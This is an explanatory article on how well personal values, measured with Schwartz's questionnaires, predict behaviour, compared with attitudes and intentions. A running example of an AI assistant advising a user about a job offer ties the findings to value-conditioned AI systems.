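# How Well Personal Values Predict Behaviour, and What This Means for AI Systems Conditioned on Values

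## What are personal values, and what would it mean to predict behaviour from them?

Personal values are broad goals, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others, that a person treats as guiding principles across situations. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires and have long studied how closely people's answers correlate with their behaviour. The question is now also practical, because developers can give a language model (a program that produces text) a description of a user's values and have it adjust its answers to fit. The usefulness of such a description depends on what the system is meant to do with it.

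Suppose an AI assistant has a record that a user ranks benevolence (the welfare of the people she sees often) above achievement (success by social standards). She is offered a demanding job with better pay, higher status and much longer hours, and asks the assistant whether to take it. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory most research in this area uses, sees a lasting conflict between these two values. He writes in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that seeking success for oneself is likely to obstruct actions that help others who need it.

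The assistant could use the record to predict her choice or to give advice that fits her values. A prediction is correct if she does what the assistant forecast, whatever her reasons. Advice fits her values if it brings up the considerations she cares about and gives them roughly the weight she would. The assistant can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. She may accept the job because her rent has gone up and her partner is out of work. A forecast that she would accept would then be right, but her ranking of benevolence would have contributed nothing to it. If the assistant had raised the question of who will sit with her father in the evenings, its advice would still have fitted her values, even though she took the job.

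Advice can also fit her values without telling her to refuse the job. If the new salary would pay for her father's care, benevolence is a reason to accept. Good advice therefore requires facts about the consequences of each option, while a good forecast requires facts about whatever influences her choice, including habits and pressures she would rather not act on. A wrong forecast is also easier to detect than poor advice, because her decision will reveal the error within days, whereas she may simply follow poor advice and never discover that it was poor.

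### Values, attitudes, preferences, intentions and traits

Values are easily confused with attitudes, preferences and intentions, but the job offer illustrates the differences. The user's *value* is the welfare of people close to her, which matters to her at work, at home and among friends. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular object or action, such as her dislike of the idea of a job with sixty-hour weeks. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, such as her present job above the new one. An *intention* is a decision to perform a particular action, such as writing on Monday to decline the offer. She might hold the value and the attitude for weeks without forming an intention.

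A *personality trait*, unlike a value, is a relatively stable pattern in how someone behaves, thinks and feels. A user who regularly drops her own work to help a colleague has a helpful disposition, whether or not she regards helping as an important goal. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, by Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, illustrates the difference with creativity. Nobody would call a person creative who never thought or acted creatively, but that person could still value creativity. Values and traits can also influence each other, since a value that repeatedly leads to the same conduct may in time show up as a trait. The paper combined 60 studies and found links between traits and values that made sense but were not generally large. This leaves room for people who value helping but seldom help, so a value score cannot replace a record of conduct.

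Values are the most general of these concepts, and much else comes between her values and the letter she writes on Monday. Schwartz defines values as going beyond specific actions and situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually refer to specific ones. Because values are so broad, one short questionnaire about them can be relevant to jobs, votes and friendships, but it contains nothing about this job.

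### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's main innovation over earlier lists of values was a rule for how values relate to one another. He derived the values from three requirements that every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of the group. Pursuing one value affects others, so some pairs are easier than others to pursue in a single action. The values form a circle when arranged by compatibility. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides usually conflict.

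The original theory divided the circle into ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into nineteen narrower ones. The table follows the order of the circle, so values in adjacent rows are also adjacent on the circle, as are the values in the first and last rows.

| Higher-order group | Original value and its goal | Refined values |
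|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
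| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | (no separate original value) | Face: protecting one's public image |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability of self and society | Personal security; societal security |
| Conservation | Tradition: respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Conformity: not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity |
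| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | (no separate original value) | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: welfare of people in one's own circle | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: welfare of all people and of nature | Concern for justice; tolerance; nature |

The four higher-order groups form two opposing pairs: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) versus self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others). The job offer involves the second pair. Because the values blend into one another, Schwartz regards the number of categories as a matter of convenience, and a researcher may use four, ten or nineteen.

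The circle has held up well as a description of how people answer value questionnaires. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found the nineteen values in the theorized order when they pooled the groups. Most individual groups matched the pooled pattern closely, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it on one of the two dimensions. The finer details are less settled. In all 15 samples of the 2012 study, benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of the predicted order. This matters little for the broad theory, because both values belong to self-transcendence.

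The circle implies that behaviour should be predicted from several values together rather than from a single value. Schwartz gives the example of attending church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The trade-off among these values guides the act, and each value contributes according to its relevance to the act and its importance to the person. A demanding job may likewise offer security to someone in debt or stimulation to someone who is bored, and a record that mentions only benevolence and achievement omits both.

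### How the questionnaire turns answers into a profile

The current instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Each item is one sentence describing what a person finds important. An item for achievement in the 2012 version reads "Being very successful is important to him." Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "values" never appears. Schwartz designed the method for people who have never put their values into words but can recognize them in somebody else.

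Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three answers for each value, and then subtracts the respondent's own average over all 57 items. Psychologists call the second step centring. Take the user and an imaginary colleague of hers:

| | Caring: three answers | Caring: average | Achievement: three answers | Achievement: average | Own average, all 57 items | Caring, centred | Achievement, centred |
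|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 6, 5, 6 | 5.67 | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | 4.80 | +0.87 | −0.13 |
| Her colleague | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 3.60 | +0.07 | +0.40 |

On the raw averages, the user cares more about achievement than her colleague does, 4.67 against 4.00. Centring, which subtracts each person's own average rating, reverses the order, because achievement is slightly below her average and well above his. The argument for centring is that some people call nearly everything important and others hardly anything, and that choices depend on trade-offs. In its guide to a 21-item version, GESIS, the German social science institute, recommends centred scores when researchers compare people's priorities or correlate single values with something else. It recommends raw scores when several values enter a regression (a formula that combines predictors) together, because that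 analysis already corrects for differences in how people use the scale.

Centring removes a person's average rating, so someone who answers 6 to every item and someone who answers 2 to every item receive the same profile of nineteen zeros. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that this average can be meaningful, because someone who rates many values highly may be more guided by values in general. If they are right, a centred profile shows which values a person would put first when they conflict, but not how much any of them matters to her, which an adviser would also want to know.

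Across the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, the median group average was +0.79 for caring and +0.08 for achievement. Putting benevolence above achievement is therefore typical, and the assistant's record that the user does so does little to distinguish her from other people. To predict whether she is more likely than others to refuse the job, a forecaster needs to know how large the gap between her two scores is compared with the gap in people like her. An assistant advising her doesn't need that comparison, because her father's welfare matters to her no less if most people feel the same about theirs.

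### Correlation, shared variance and reliability

Most of the evidence on values and behaviour comes as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures go together across a group of people. At 1, everyone's scores fall on a rising straight line, so either measure predicts the other exactly. At 0, the measures have no straight-line relation. A negative correlation means that people high on one measure tend to be low on the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance, or spread among people, that the two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means 25 per cent of the variance is shared, and a correlation of 0.2 means only 4 per cent is.

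In the studies that Parks-Leduc and colleagues combined, power values correlated at −0.57 with the trait of agreeableness where researchers had centred the value scores, and at −0.25 where they had not. Power values and agreeableness therefore shared 32 per cent of their variance with centred scores and 6 per cent with uncentred ones. The comparison is imperfect because no study reported both figures. Borg and Bardi point out that the two kinds of score also differ in meaning, since a centred score measures how much power matters to a person relative to everything else the questionnaire covers. A correlation between values and behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of score was used.

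Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people, rather than error or passing circumstance. A bathroom scale that gave a different weight each time the same person stepped on it would have low reliability, and no formula could predict much from its readings. The same applies to measures of values. Based on figures Schwartz and colleagues published for the six-point version of their 2012 questionnaire, true differences accounted for about 52 per cent of the variation in scores for caring and 56 per cent for achievement. The rest was noise, and ranking one value above the other combines the noise in both scores.

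The revised questionnaire has a similar weakness for some values. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that rises as the answers to items for the same value agree more closely. Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average alpha of 0.70 for the nineteen values, but 0.60 for achievement and 0.47 for humility. The four higher-order groups, which pool many more items, averaged 0.84. An assistant could therefore rely more on the statement that the user puts self-transcendence above self-enhancement, but that statement doesn't distinguish caring about her family from caring about social justice. Shorter questionnaires have lower alphas. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives an average of 0.57 for the ten values in the 21-item version. Even a high alpha somewhat overstates a measure's reliability, because people give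 all their answers in one sitting, and a mood that affects every answer for a value makes those answers agree more.

Noise in the measure of either a value or a behaviour pulls the observed correlation between them towards zero. If the true correlation were 0.40 and the value score had a reliability of 0.60, a researcher who measured the behaviour perfectly would still observe a correlation of only about 0.31 (0.40 multiplied by the square root of 0.60). A weak observed correlation may therefore mean that the value and the behaviour are weakly related, or that they are more strongly related but poorly measured.

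### Three claims about values

The statement that values matter for behaviour can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that people differ in their values in ways a questionnaire can detect. The questionnaire's reliabilities and the circular arrangement of values support this claim, and it can be tested without observing behaviour.

Another claim is that people who score higher on a value do more of what expresses it, averaged over many occasions. Schwartz lists expected links between values and choice of university major, environmental behaviour, religious observance, voting and other behaviour, in countries from Brazil to China. These links make it hard to dismiss people's answers about their values as lip service. Their strength is a separate question, and a link can be real across a group but leave most of any one person's behaviour unexplained.

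The most demanding claim is that values predict one act by one person. Suppose that people high in benevolence agree to help a colleague on 60 per cent of occasions and people low in it on 40 per cent. A researcher who counted how often each person helped over a hundred independent occasions could tell the two groups apart almost without error. But someone who knew only how benevolent a person was, and guessed whether that person would help this afternoon, would be right six times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss. The figures are invented, but the difference in accuracy comes entirely from counting many occasions instead of one, and would remain even if the questionnaire measured values without error.

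An assistant relies on this last claim when it forecasts whether the user will take the job. To help her think the offer over, it only needs a profile that is roughly right about what she cares about, but it also has to find out about the hours, the money and her father, which the 57 items don't cover.

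## How closely do people's values track what they do?

People who consider a value more important usually do things that express it more often, but the difference tends to be small. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask people how much various values matter to them and how often they have done certain things, then correlate the two sets of answers. The strength of the correlation depends a good deal on which behaviours the researchers ask about and who reports them.

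### Acts that researchers chose to fit a value

Researchers usually start from the values and, for each one, list value-expressive behaviours, which are acts they judge to mainly serve that value. Schwartz and his co-workers have used lists that include doing risky things for the thrill of it (stimulation), celebrating religious or ethnic holidays (tradition) and looking after a sick friend or relative (caring).

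In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) applied this procedure to the ten original values in three studies. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviour that expresses them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. They suspected that social norms partly hide the influence of values, because people who feel obliged to do something may do it whether or not they hold the value it expresses.

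This pattern limits what the assistant in the job-offer example can predict. The assistant has a record that the user ranks benevolence above achievement, but both values are in the group most weakly related to behaviour. A record that she ranks stimulation above tradition would have allowed a more reliable prediction, though about a different part of her life.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017), in *Value Tradeoffs Propel and Inhibit Behavior*, extended the test to the nineteen refined values, with 1,857 people in four countries. Participants and their partners both rated the participants' behaviour. Stimulation correlated at 0.47 with the behaviour that expresses it, which means the two share 22 per cent of their variance. For face, the value of protecting one's public image, the correlation was 0.31 and the shared variance was just under 10 per cent.

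Figures like these are probably near the highest one could expect for a single value, since the researchers picked the acts for their fit. Some items also come close to restating the value. For example, one of the "acts" that express the value of face is wondering whether people are gossiping about oneself. A partner cannot see this thought, and someone who reports having it often is more or less reporting the value again.

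### Everyday acts that nobody chose for their values

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, started from the acts instead. They took 209 items from an existing inventory of everyday activities, ranging from washing dishes and gardening to praying, gambling and trading shares. The inventory's author had not selected the items with values in mind. The analysis covered 703 people in Poland, who reported how often they had done each activity, on a scale from "never in my life" to "more than ten times in the past year". About two weeks later they filled in the 57-item values questionnaire. The researchers centred the value scores and correlated every act with every value, holding age and gender constant.

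Most of the correlations were weak. Only tradition and self-direction in thought correlated at 0.30 or higher with any act. Some of the near-zero results are more surprising than the high ones. Giving money to charity correlated at −0.01 with both forms of benevolence, caring and dependability. Concern for justice may be more relevant to giving, since benevolence concerns people in one's own circle, but the correlation was only 0.05. Volunteering for a club or organization correlated at 0.04 with caring and 0.07 with concern for justice.

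Skimina and colleagues then took the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value, reversed the scores of those with negative correlations, and combined the ten into a set. After adjustment for age and gender, the sets' correlations with their values ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.32. Without the adjustment, the mean was 0.37. Sets usually correlate with values more strongly than single acts do, because much of what is specific to each act averages out. The table gives the results for five values, and its last row shows roughly what chance alone would produce.

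| Value | Strongest single act | Average size of the ten strongest correlations | Set of ten acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Listened to a religious programme, 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Self-direction in thought | Bought a book, 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Hedonism | Became intoxicated, 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Achievement | Listened to a religious programme, −0.21 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Caring | Read a fashion-related book, −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
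| A value unrelated to any of the acts | About 0.11 in either direction | About 0.09 | Up to about 0.28 |

The figures in the last column overstate how strongly these sets would correlate with the values in a new sample. The researchers selected the ten strongest of 209 correlations and then measured the strength of the set in the same sample. Chance affects every correlation in a sample of 703 people, and selecting the largest ones favours those that chance inflated. Even if a value had no true relation to any of the 209 acts, and the acts were unrelated to one another, the ten largest correlations would average about 0.09 in size. Once the negative ones had been reversed, the set would correlate with the value at about 0.28.

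Real acts overlap, since people who pray also tend to go to church, and this overlap lowers the correlation that chance can produce. Chance cannot explain the results for tradition, because a correlation of 0.37 is nearly ten times a typical chance correlation in this sample. For caring, however, a good part of the 0.31 correlation may be due to chance. No single act has a correlation above 0.15, and the ten acts in the set include surfing the internet and using public transport. Choosing the acts in one half of the sample and testing the set in the other half would give a fairer estimate.

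Personality traits tracked behaviour somewhat more closely than values did in an earlier, similar study. Elleman and co-workers, whose approach Skimina and colleagues adapted, used 200 items from the same inventory to study the Big Five, the broad dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality. The average of each trait's ten strongest correlations with behaviour ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion. In the Polish data, the corresponding averages for values range from 0.11 to 0.27. The comparison is rough because choosing the strongest correlations inflates both ranges, and Elleman's team did not adjust for age and gender.

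### Opposing values and acts with two meanings

The four-country study supported Schwartz's view that trade-offs between values guide behaviour. Values on one side of the circle promoted a behaviour, and values on the opposite side inhibited it. The Polish data show the same pattern in behaviours that were not chosen to demonstrate it. Listening to religious programmes correlated with tradition at 0.37 and with hedonism at −0.25. Becoming intoxicated correlated with hedonism at 0.26 and with conformity to rules at −0.19.

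Adding the opposing value to a formula improves its predictions less than one might expect from these pairs of numbers, because people who score high on one side of the circle already tend to score low on the other. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, a survey that used centred scores, found a correlation of −0.62 between openness to change and conservation. Suppose an act correlates at 0.25 with one value and −0.25 with its opposite, and the two values correlate at −0.6. The best formula combining them will correlate with the act at 0.28, only slightly more strongly than either value alone. The trade-off matters more for understanding the act than for predicting it, since it shows what a person gives up by performing it.

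Some acts don't fit this scheme because different people perform them for opposite reasons. Skimina and colleagues credit the idea to Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and co-workers, who call such acts value-ambivalent. Values on one side of the circle may motivate an act in some people, while values on the other side motivate it in others. The two associations cancel, so the correlation across the whole group is close to zero.

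Accepting the demanding job could be an act of this kind. Suppose that benevolence correlates with accepting at 0.30 among people whose relatives need paid care, and at −0.30 among people whose relatives mainly need their company. A study with equal numbers of both groups will find a correlation near zero, although values matter as much for this choice as for many others. A better questionnaire would not help, because the forecaster has to know what taking the job would mean to each person.

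Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, suspected that values guide behaviour more closely in people who hold them strongly. An ordinary correlation can hide this difference because it gives one figure for the whole sample. They therefore estimated quantile correlations, which show how strongly two measures are related at different points of a distribution. Here the distribution ran from people who give a value little importance to people who give it a great deal.

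People who cared more about a value performed more of the acts that express it, and differences in importance were more strongly related to behaviour among people who cared a lot about the value than among those who cared little. The pattern held both for acts that the researchers had chosen to express values and for behaviour that circumstances restrict heavily, such as the share of spending that goes on clothing and footwear. This makes sense if a value has to reach some level of importance before it can outweigh habit and convenience. For example, somebody who finds tradition slightly unimportant and somebody who finds it very unimportant will both stay at home on a religious holiday.

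Lee and colleagues' result suggests that a forecaster should rely more on the values a person rates higher than other people do. The user's high rating of benevolence is therefore weak evidence of how the user will behave, because most people also rate it highly. The study also used people's own reports of their behaviour, so those who hold a value strongly may be more inclined to remember acting on it.

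### What self-report adds and takes away

Nearly all of these correlations come from people's own reports of both their values and their behaviour. Someone who likes to think of herself as caring may rate caring as important and also recall more occasions on which she helped. Her two answers then agree partly because they express the same self-image, which makes the correlation higher than it would be between people's values and their actual behaviour.

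The order of the questions can add to the problem, because correlations are stronger when people answer the questions about behaviour first. A person who has just reported going to three religious festivals may infer that tradition matters to her, or may want her answers to look consistent. Skimina and colleagues also asked about behaviour first, but they waited about two weeks before asking about values, to weaken such effects. Their correlations for single acts were low, though probably more because of the acts they chose than because of the delay.

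Reports from other people offer a partial check on self-ratings. In the four-country study, self-ratings and partner ratings of behaviour correlated at only 0.43. Some of the disagreement must come from self-flattery and faulty memory, and some from partners not seeing what happens at work. A single rating of behaviour is noisy, just as a value score is. If the two ratings were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would have a reliability of 0.43. A true correlation of 0.46 between a value and a behaviour would then appear as about 0.30.

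Self-report therefore raises the figures when people's self-image shapes their answers about both values and behaviour, and lowers them when people answer carelessly or don't know the answer. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger. Studies are more informative on this point when somebody else observed the behaviour or the person had something to lose.

### Cheating, classrooms and votes

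In *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, Feldman, Chao and colleagues paid 135 Indian online workers ten US cents to complete a survey that included a 21-item values questionnaire. The researchers then told them that European Union rules required the sponsor to pay EU residents two cents more, and that nobody could check where a participant lived. In fact, the survey software recorded locations, so the researchers knew that anyone who claimed the bonus was lying.

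Lying correlated at 0.20 with self-enhancement values (power and achievement) and at −0.20 with conservation values. It showed no clear relation to self-transcendence. Feldman and colleagues had predicted a weaker effect for self-transcendence, reasoning that concern for others restrains people mainly when a lie would hurt a particular person. The sample was only 135 people, so the 0.20 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.36.

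The same researchers also studied attitudes towards unethical conduct, such as whether it is acceptable to claim credit for a colleague's work. In a meta-analysis that pooled 12 samples with 105,928 people, tolerance of such conduct correlated with self-enhancement at 0.31 and with conservation at −0.26. The correlation of 0.31 is about 50% stronger than the 0.20 found for cheating in the laboratory, but part of that gap may arise because only the pooled figures were corrected for measurement error. If the values questionnaire had a reliability of 0.70, correcting for it would raise the laboratory figure to about 0.24.

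In a third study, Feldman and colleagues analysed the Facebook posts of 1,024 users. A computer program searched for features that earlier research had linked to lying, such as fewer uses of "I" and more words for negative emotions. They report the same broad pattern of values as in their other studies. But the measure is crude. In the research that produced it, the formulas correctly distinguished lies from truthful statements at most 67 per cent of the time, so a post with these features may be honest.

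Teachers see children's behaviour over a longer period than a one-off test can cover. Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, followed 1,342 Swiss schoolchildren, aged about seven on average, through four rounds of data collection. The children ranked twenty stickers by importance, each showing a character doing something that represents a value. Their teachers separately rated how far each child obeyed rules, supported others, competed and showed an interest in learning. On a map of the results, behaviours lay closest to the values they were supposed to express and farthest from the opposing ones. Because the children did not rate their own behaviour, they could not have produced this pattern by describing themselves consistently. However, such a map shows only the order of the relations, not their size.

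Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues also describe earlier work in schools. Berson and Oreg found that pupils who valued conservation were more disciplined, and that those who valued openness to change were more interested in learning. Benish-Weisman and co-workers found that children's values affected the matching behaviour at school, except for self-transcendence. This resembles the marginal result for benevolence in Bardi and Schwartz's studies. Schools expect all children to be kind to one another, so a child's own values may make less difference to how kindly they behave.

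Voting is more consequential, and people do it in private. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) used survey answers from 20,464 voters. The voters reported their own choices, but political scientists rated the parties' positions, so a voter who misunderstood what her party stood for could not make her vote look more consistent with her values than it was.

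Voters' personal values shared 8 per cent of the variance (a correlation of about 0.28) with the position of the party they chose on cultural questions, which runs from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist. They shared 4 per cent (about 0.20) with the party's position on economic questions and 1 per cent (about 0.10) with its populism. Universalism contributed most, and voters who valued it more chose parties further to the left. The survey measured nine of the ten values with only two items each, which lowers these figures somewhat.

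Voters need to know what a party stands for before they can use their values to choose it. As Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen had predicted, values were generally more strongly related to voting among people with more education. The slope linking universalism to economically left-wing voting was −0.40 among graduates, against −0.26 in the whole sample. On cultural issues, values also mattered more when a party campaigned heavily on those issues. Values seem to guide a choice better when the person can see how the options bear on them, and an adviser can supply that information.

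Concern for others looks like a better predictor of behaviour in recent large-scale comparisons than it did in the classic studies of single values. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal‐Desmarais, 2024) analysed four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. Orientations towards other people generally went with more helpful and less harmful conduct, consistently across countries. Orientations towards the self tended to go with more helpful and more harmful conduct, but the effects were smaller, and the link to helpful conduct varied a good deal between countries. These orientations include motives and personality traits as well as values, and the outcomes include attitudes as well as behaviour, so the result doesn't contradict the marginal relation that Bardi and Schwartz found between benevolence values alone and benevolent acts.

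*Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* also pools studies of prosocial and antisocial behaviour, and compares the whole pattern of values behind each. The comparison is useful because the two kinds of behaviour need not have opposite motives. A person can avoid harming others because they respect rules, without much wanting to help them. This may be true of the workers who declined to lie for two cents.

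### Do values cause the behaviour?

A correlation between a value and an act does not show that the value caused the act. Religious parents may teach a child both to value tradition and to attend church, and the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. In the Polish study, the acts also took place before the participants rated their values.

Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision Making*, tested experimentally whether values influence choices. They primed some participants with environmental values, bringing these values to mind without asking anyone to act on them. Participants then chose among television sets that differed in how environmentally friendly they were. Priming shifted choices towards greener sets only among people who already saw environmental values as central to who they were. Verplanken and Holland concluded that a value guides a choice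 only if it is both central to the person and active in their mind at the time.

This would explain why values often fail to predict behaviour even when people hold them sincerely. The user may care deeply about her father and still spend an hour comparing salaries without thinking of him. An assistant that mentioned his evenings would be doing roughly what the experimenters did, and might change the choice it was trying to predict.

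As in any priming study, the researchers could randomly assign the reminder but not the value itself. People with strong environmental values may also know more about energy use, so the reminder may have worked by prompting them to use that knowledge.

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, extended the method to opposing values. People reminded of achievement did better at a task and were less helpful than people reminded of benevolence. The experiment supports the trade-off the circle predicts, since a reminder of one value affected behaviour that serves its opposite.

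Priming research calls for caution because other laboratories have failed to reproduce several of its best-known results, including the claim that words connected with old age made people walk more slowly. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) pooled 133 studies in which people had incidentally seen words connected with an action or a goal. The average effect on behaviour was about a third of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, and it was larger for goals that people valued more. This result supports the general mechanism, but it is weaker support for the television experiment, which used its own materials and a different kind of choice.

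Behaviour also influences values. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out what they care about partly by observing what they do. A student who starts studying every evening because her course requires it may come to see herself as someone who values achievement.

The best evidence for this comes from studies that follow young people over time, several of which Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues review. Among Israeli adolescents, a decline in aggression was associated with a later rise in the priority of self-transcendence values. Among Italian adolescents, aggressive behaviour predicted a later decline in both self-transcendence and conservation values. In a study of eleven-year-olds, values predicted changes in behaviour and behaviour predicted changes in values. In older children, values seem to influence behaviour more than behaviour influences values.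 Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues expected that the reverse might hold for younger children, who find it easier to think about what they do than about abstract goals.

These studies cannot rule out every outside cause. For example, a new group of friends might first make a boy less aggressive and then, more slowly, change what he cares about. But the studies do establish the order of events, which a single questionnaire cannot.

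Such effects have less scope in adults, whose values change less. In the Italian survey from the pandemic, scores on the four higher-order groups of values correlated at between 0.71 and 0.78 from one wave to the next, and average scores hardly changed, even though daily life had changed greatly. Adult behaviour may still shape values slowly. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen describe a voter who picks a party because its leader has a nice voice, notices that the party campaigns for environmental regulation, and ends up considering nature important. Some of the 8 per cent that values share with cultural voting could have arisen this way.

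The direction of influence between values and behaviour matters for prediction mainly when a system has other information about the user. If her values partly reflect her past behaviour, a system that already has a record of that behaviour will gain less from her questionnaire than the correlations suggest. The difficulty for an adviser is that what she does next may change her values. Ten years of sixty-hour weeks might lead her to value achievement more than she does now, so advice that fits her present values might not fit her later ones.

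## Do attitudes and intentions predict behaviour better than values do?

Attitudes and intentions predict a particular act better than values do when researchers ask about that specific act. An attitude towards something broad, such as religion or birth control in general, may predict the act no better than a value would. Psychologists took decades to work this out. They began by disputing whether questionnaire answers have much to do with what people do, a doubt that applies equally to values.

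### LaPiere's journey and Wicker's review

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the United States, Richard LaPiere toured the country with a young Chinese couple. Armitage and Christian recount in *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (2003) that LaPiere kept notes, without the couple's knowledge, on how hotels and restaurants treated them. Only one of about 250 establishments turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not.

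The study could not show that attitudes don't guide behaviour, although many readers took it as proof of this. Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, point out that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and that the couple arrived with a white man. Staff may also have wanted the money or wanted to avoid a scene. Wallace and co-workers later examined this kind of social pressure across many studies.

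The results are also statistically limited, because only one of the 250 visits ended in a refusal, which left almost no differences in behaviour for attitudes to predict. LaPiere did find a very large gap between what establishments said and what they did. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that he meant this as a warning against assuming that an answer on paper shows how someone will act in a specific situation.

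Other researchers did calculate correlations, and found weak ones. In 1937 Corey measured attitudes to cheating with a highly reliable questionnaire and found a correlation of 0.02 with actual cheating. Wicker reviewed 42 studies in 1969 and found an average correlation of about 0.15, which means that attitudes and behaviour shared about 2 per cent of their variance. Wicker concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behaviour than closely related to it.

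Critics replied that Wicker had relied mainly on laboratory experiments, whereas surveys of voters, for example, had found that attitudes to candidates were closely related to votes. *Attitudes and behavior*, another review of this literature, concluded that most studies found relations strong enough to suggest important causes, but too weak for answers about attitudes to replace measurements of behaviour. Researchers then began to study when attitudes predict behaviour, rather than whether they do.

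### Matching the question to the act

The most influential answer came from Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*. They described every act by four elements: action, target, context and time. In the job-offer example, the action is accepting, the target is this job, the context is the user's present circumstances, including her father's need for company, and the time is this week. An attitude has the same four elements, although a questionnaire may not specify all of them. Ajzen and Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act well only if its elements match those of the act. In their review, they found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only where at least the action and target matched.

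The principle explains much of the early failure to predict behaviour from attitudes. LaPiere asked in his letter about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had dealt with one particular couple, accompanied by LaPiere himself. Researchers had likewise used general attitudes to religion to predict church attendance, but someone who thinks well of religion may stay at home on Sunday because she dislikes the local minister or prefers to pray alone.

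Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, provide the clearest demonstration. They followed 244 married women in a Midwestern city for two years and compared how well several attitudes predicted whether the women used birth control pills. The table gives the correlations, which Frymier and Nadler reproduce, and the variance each attitude shared with pill use.

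| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill over two years | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 | 1% |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 | 28% |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 | 33% |

The behaviour is the same in every row, so the differences in correlation come entirely from the question. A woman who approves of birth control may use another method or be trying for a child, neither of which can be inferred from her approval. Most of the improvement comes from specifying the target (the pill) and the action (using it). Adding the time period raises the correlation only slightly, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's finding that action and target matter most.

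Even the specific attitude left two-thirds of the variance unexplained. Davidson and Jaccard found that attitudes predicted behaviour less well when the behaviour depended on events outside a woman's control, when two years rather than one had passed since they measured her attitude, and when her views had changed during the first year. Habit may also explain part of the 0.57 correlation. A woman who was already taking the pill when the study began probably rated taking it favourably, and might have continued out of habit.

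Values fail the matching test by definition, because they are goals that apply across situations and don't specify an action, target, context or time. The user's benevolence score, as a predictor of whether she will accept this job, is more like the attitude in the first row of the table than the one in the last.

### What the pooled studies show

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined six meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes or intentions first and behaviour later. Attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.30 across 426 studies, and intentions at 0.42 across 465. Attitudes therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and intentions for 18 per cent.

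Conner and Norman also report partial correlations that hold past behaviour constant. These show whether people with more favourable attitudes or firmer intentions later behaved differently from others who had behaved the same way before.

| Behaviour | Attitude and behaviour | Holding past behaviour constant | Intention and behaviour | Holding past behaviour constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condom use | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
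| Exercise | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
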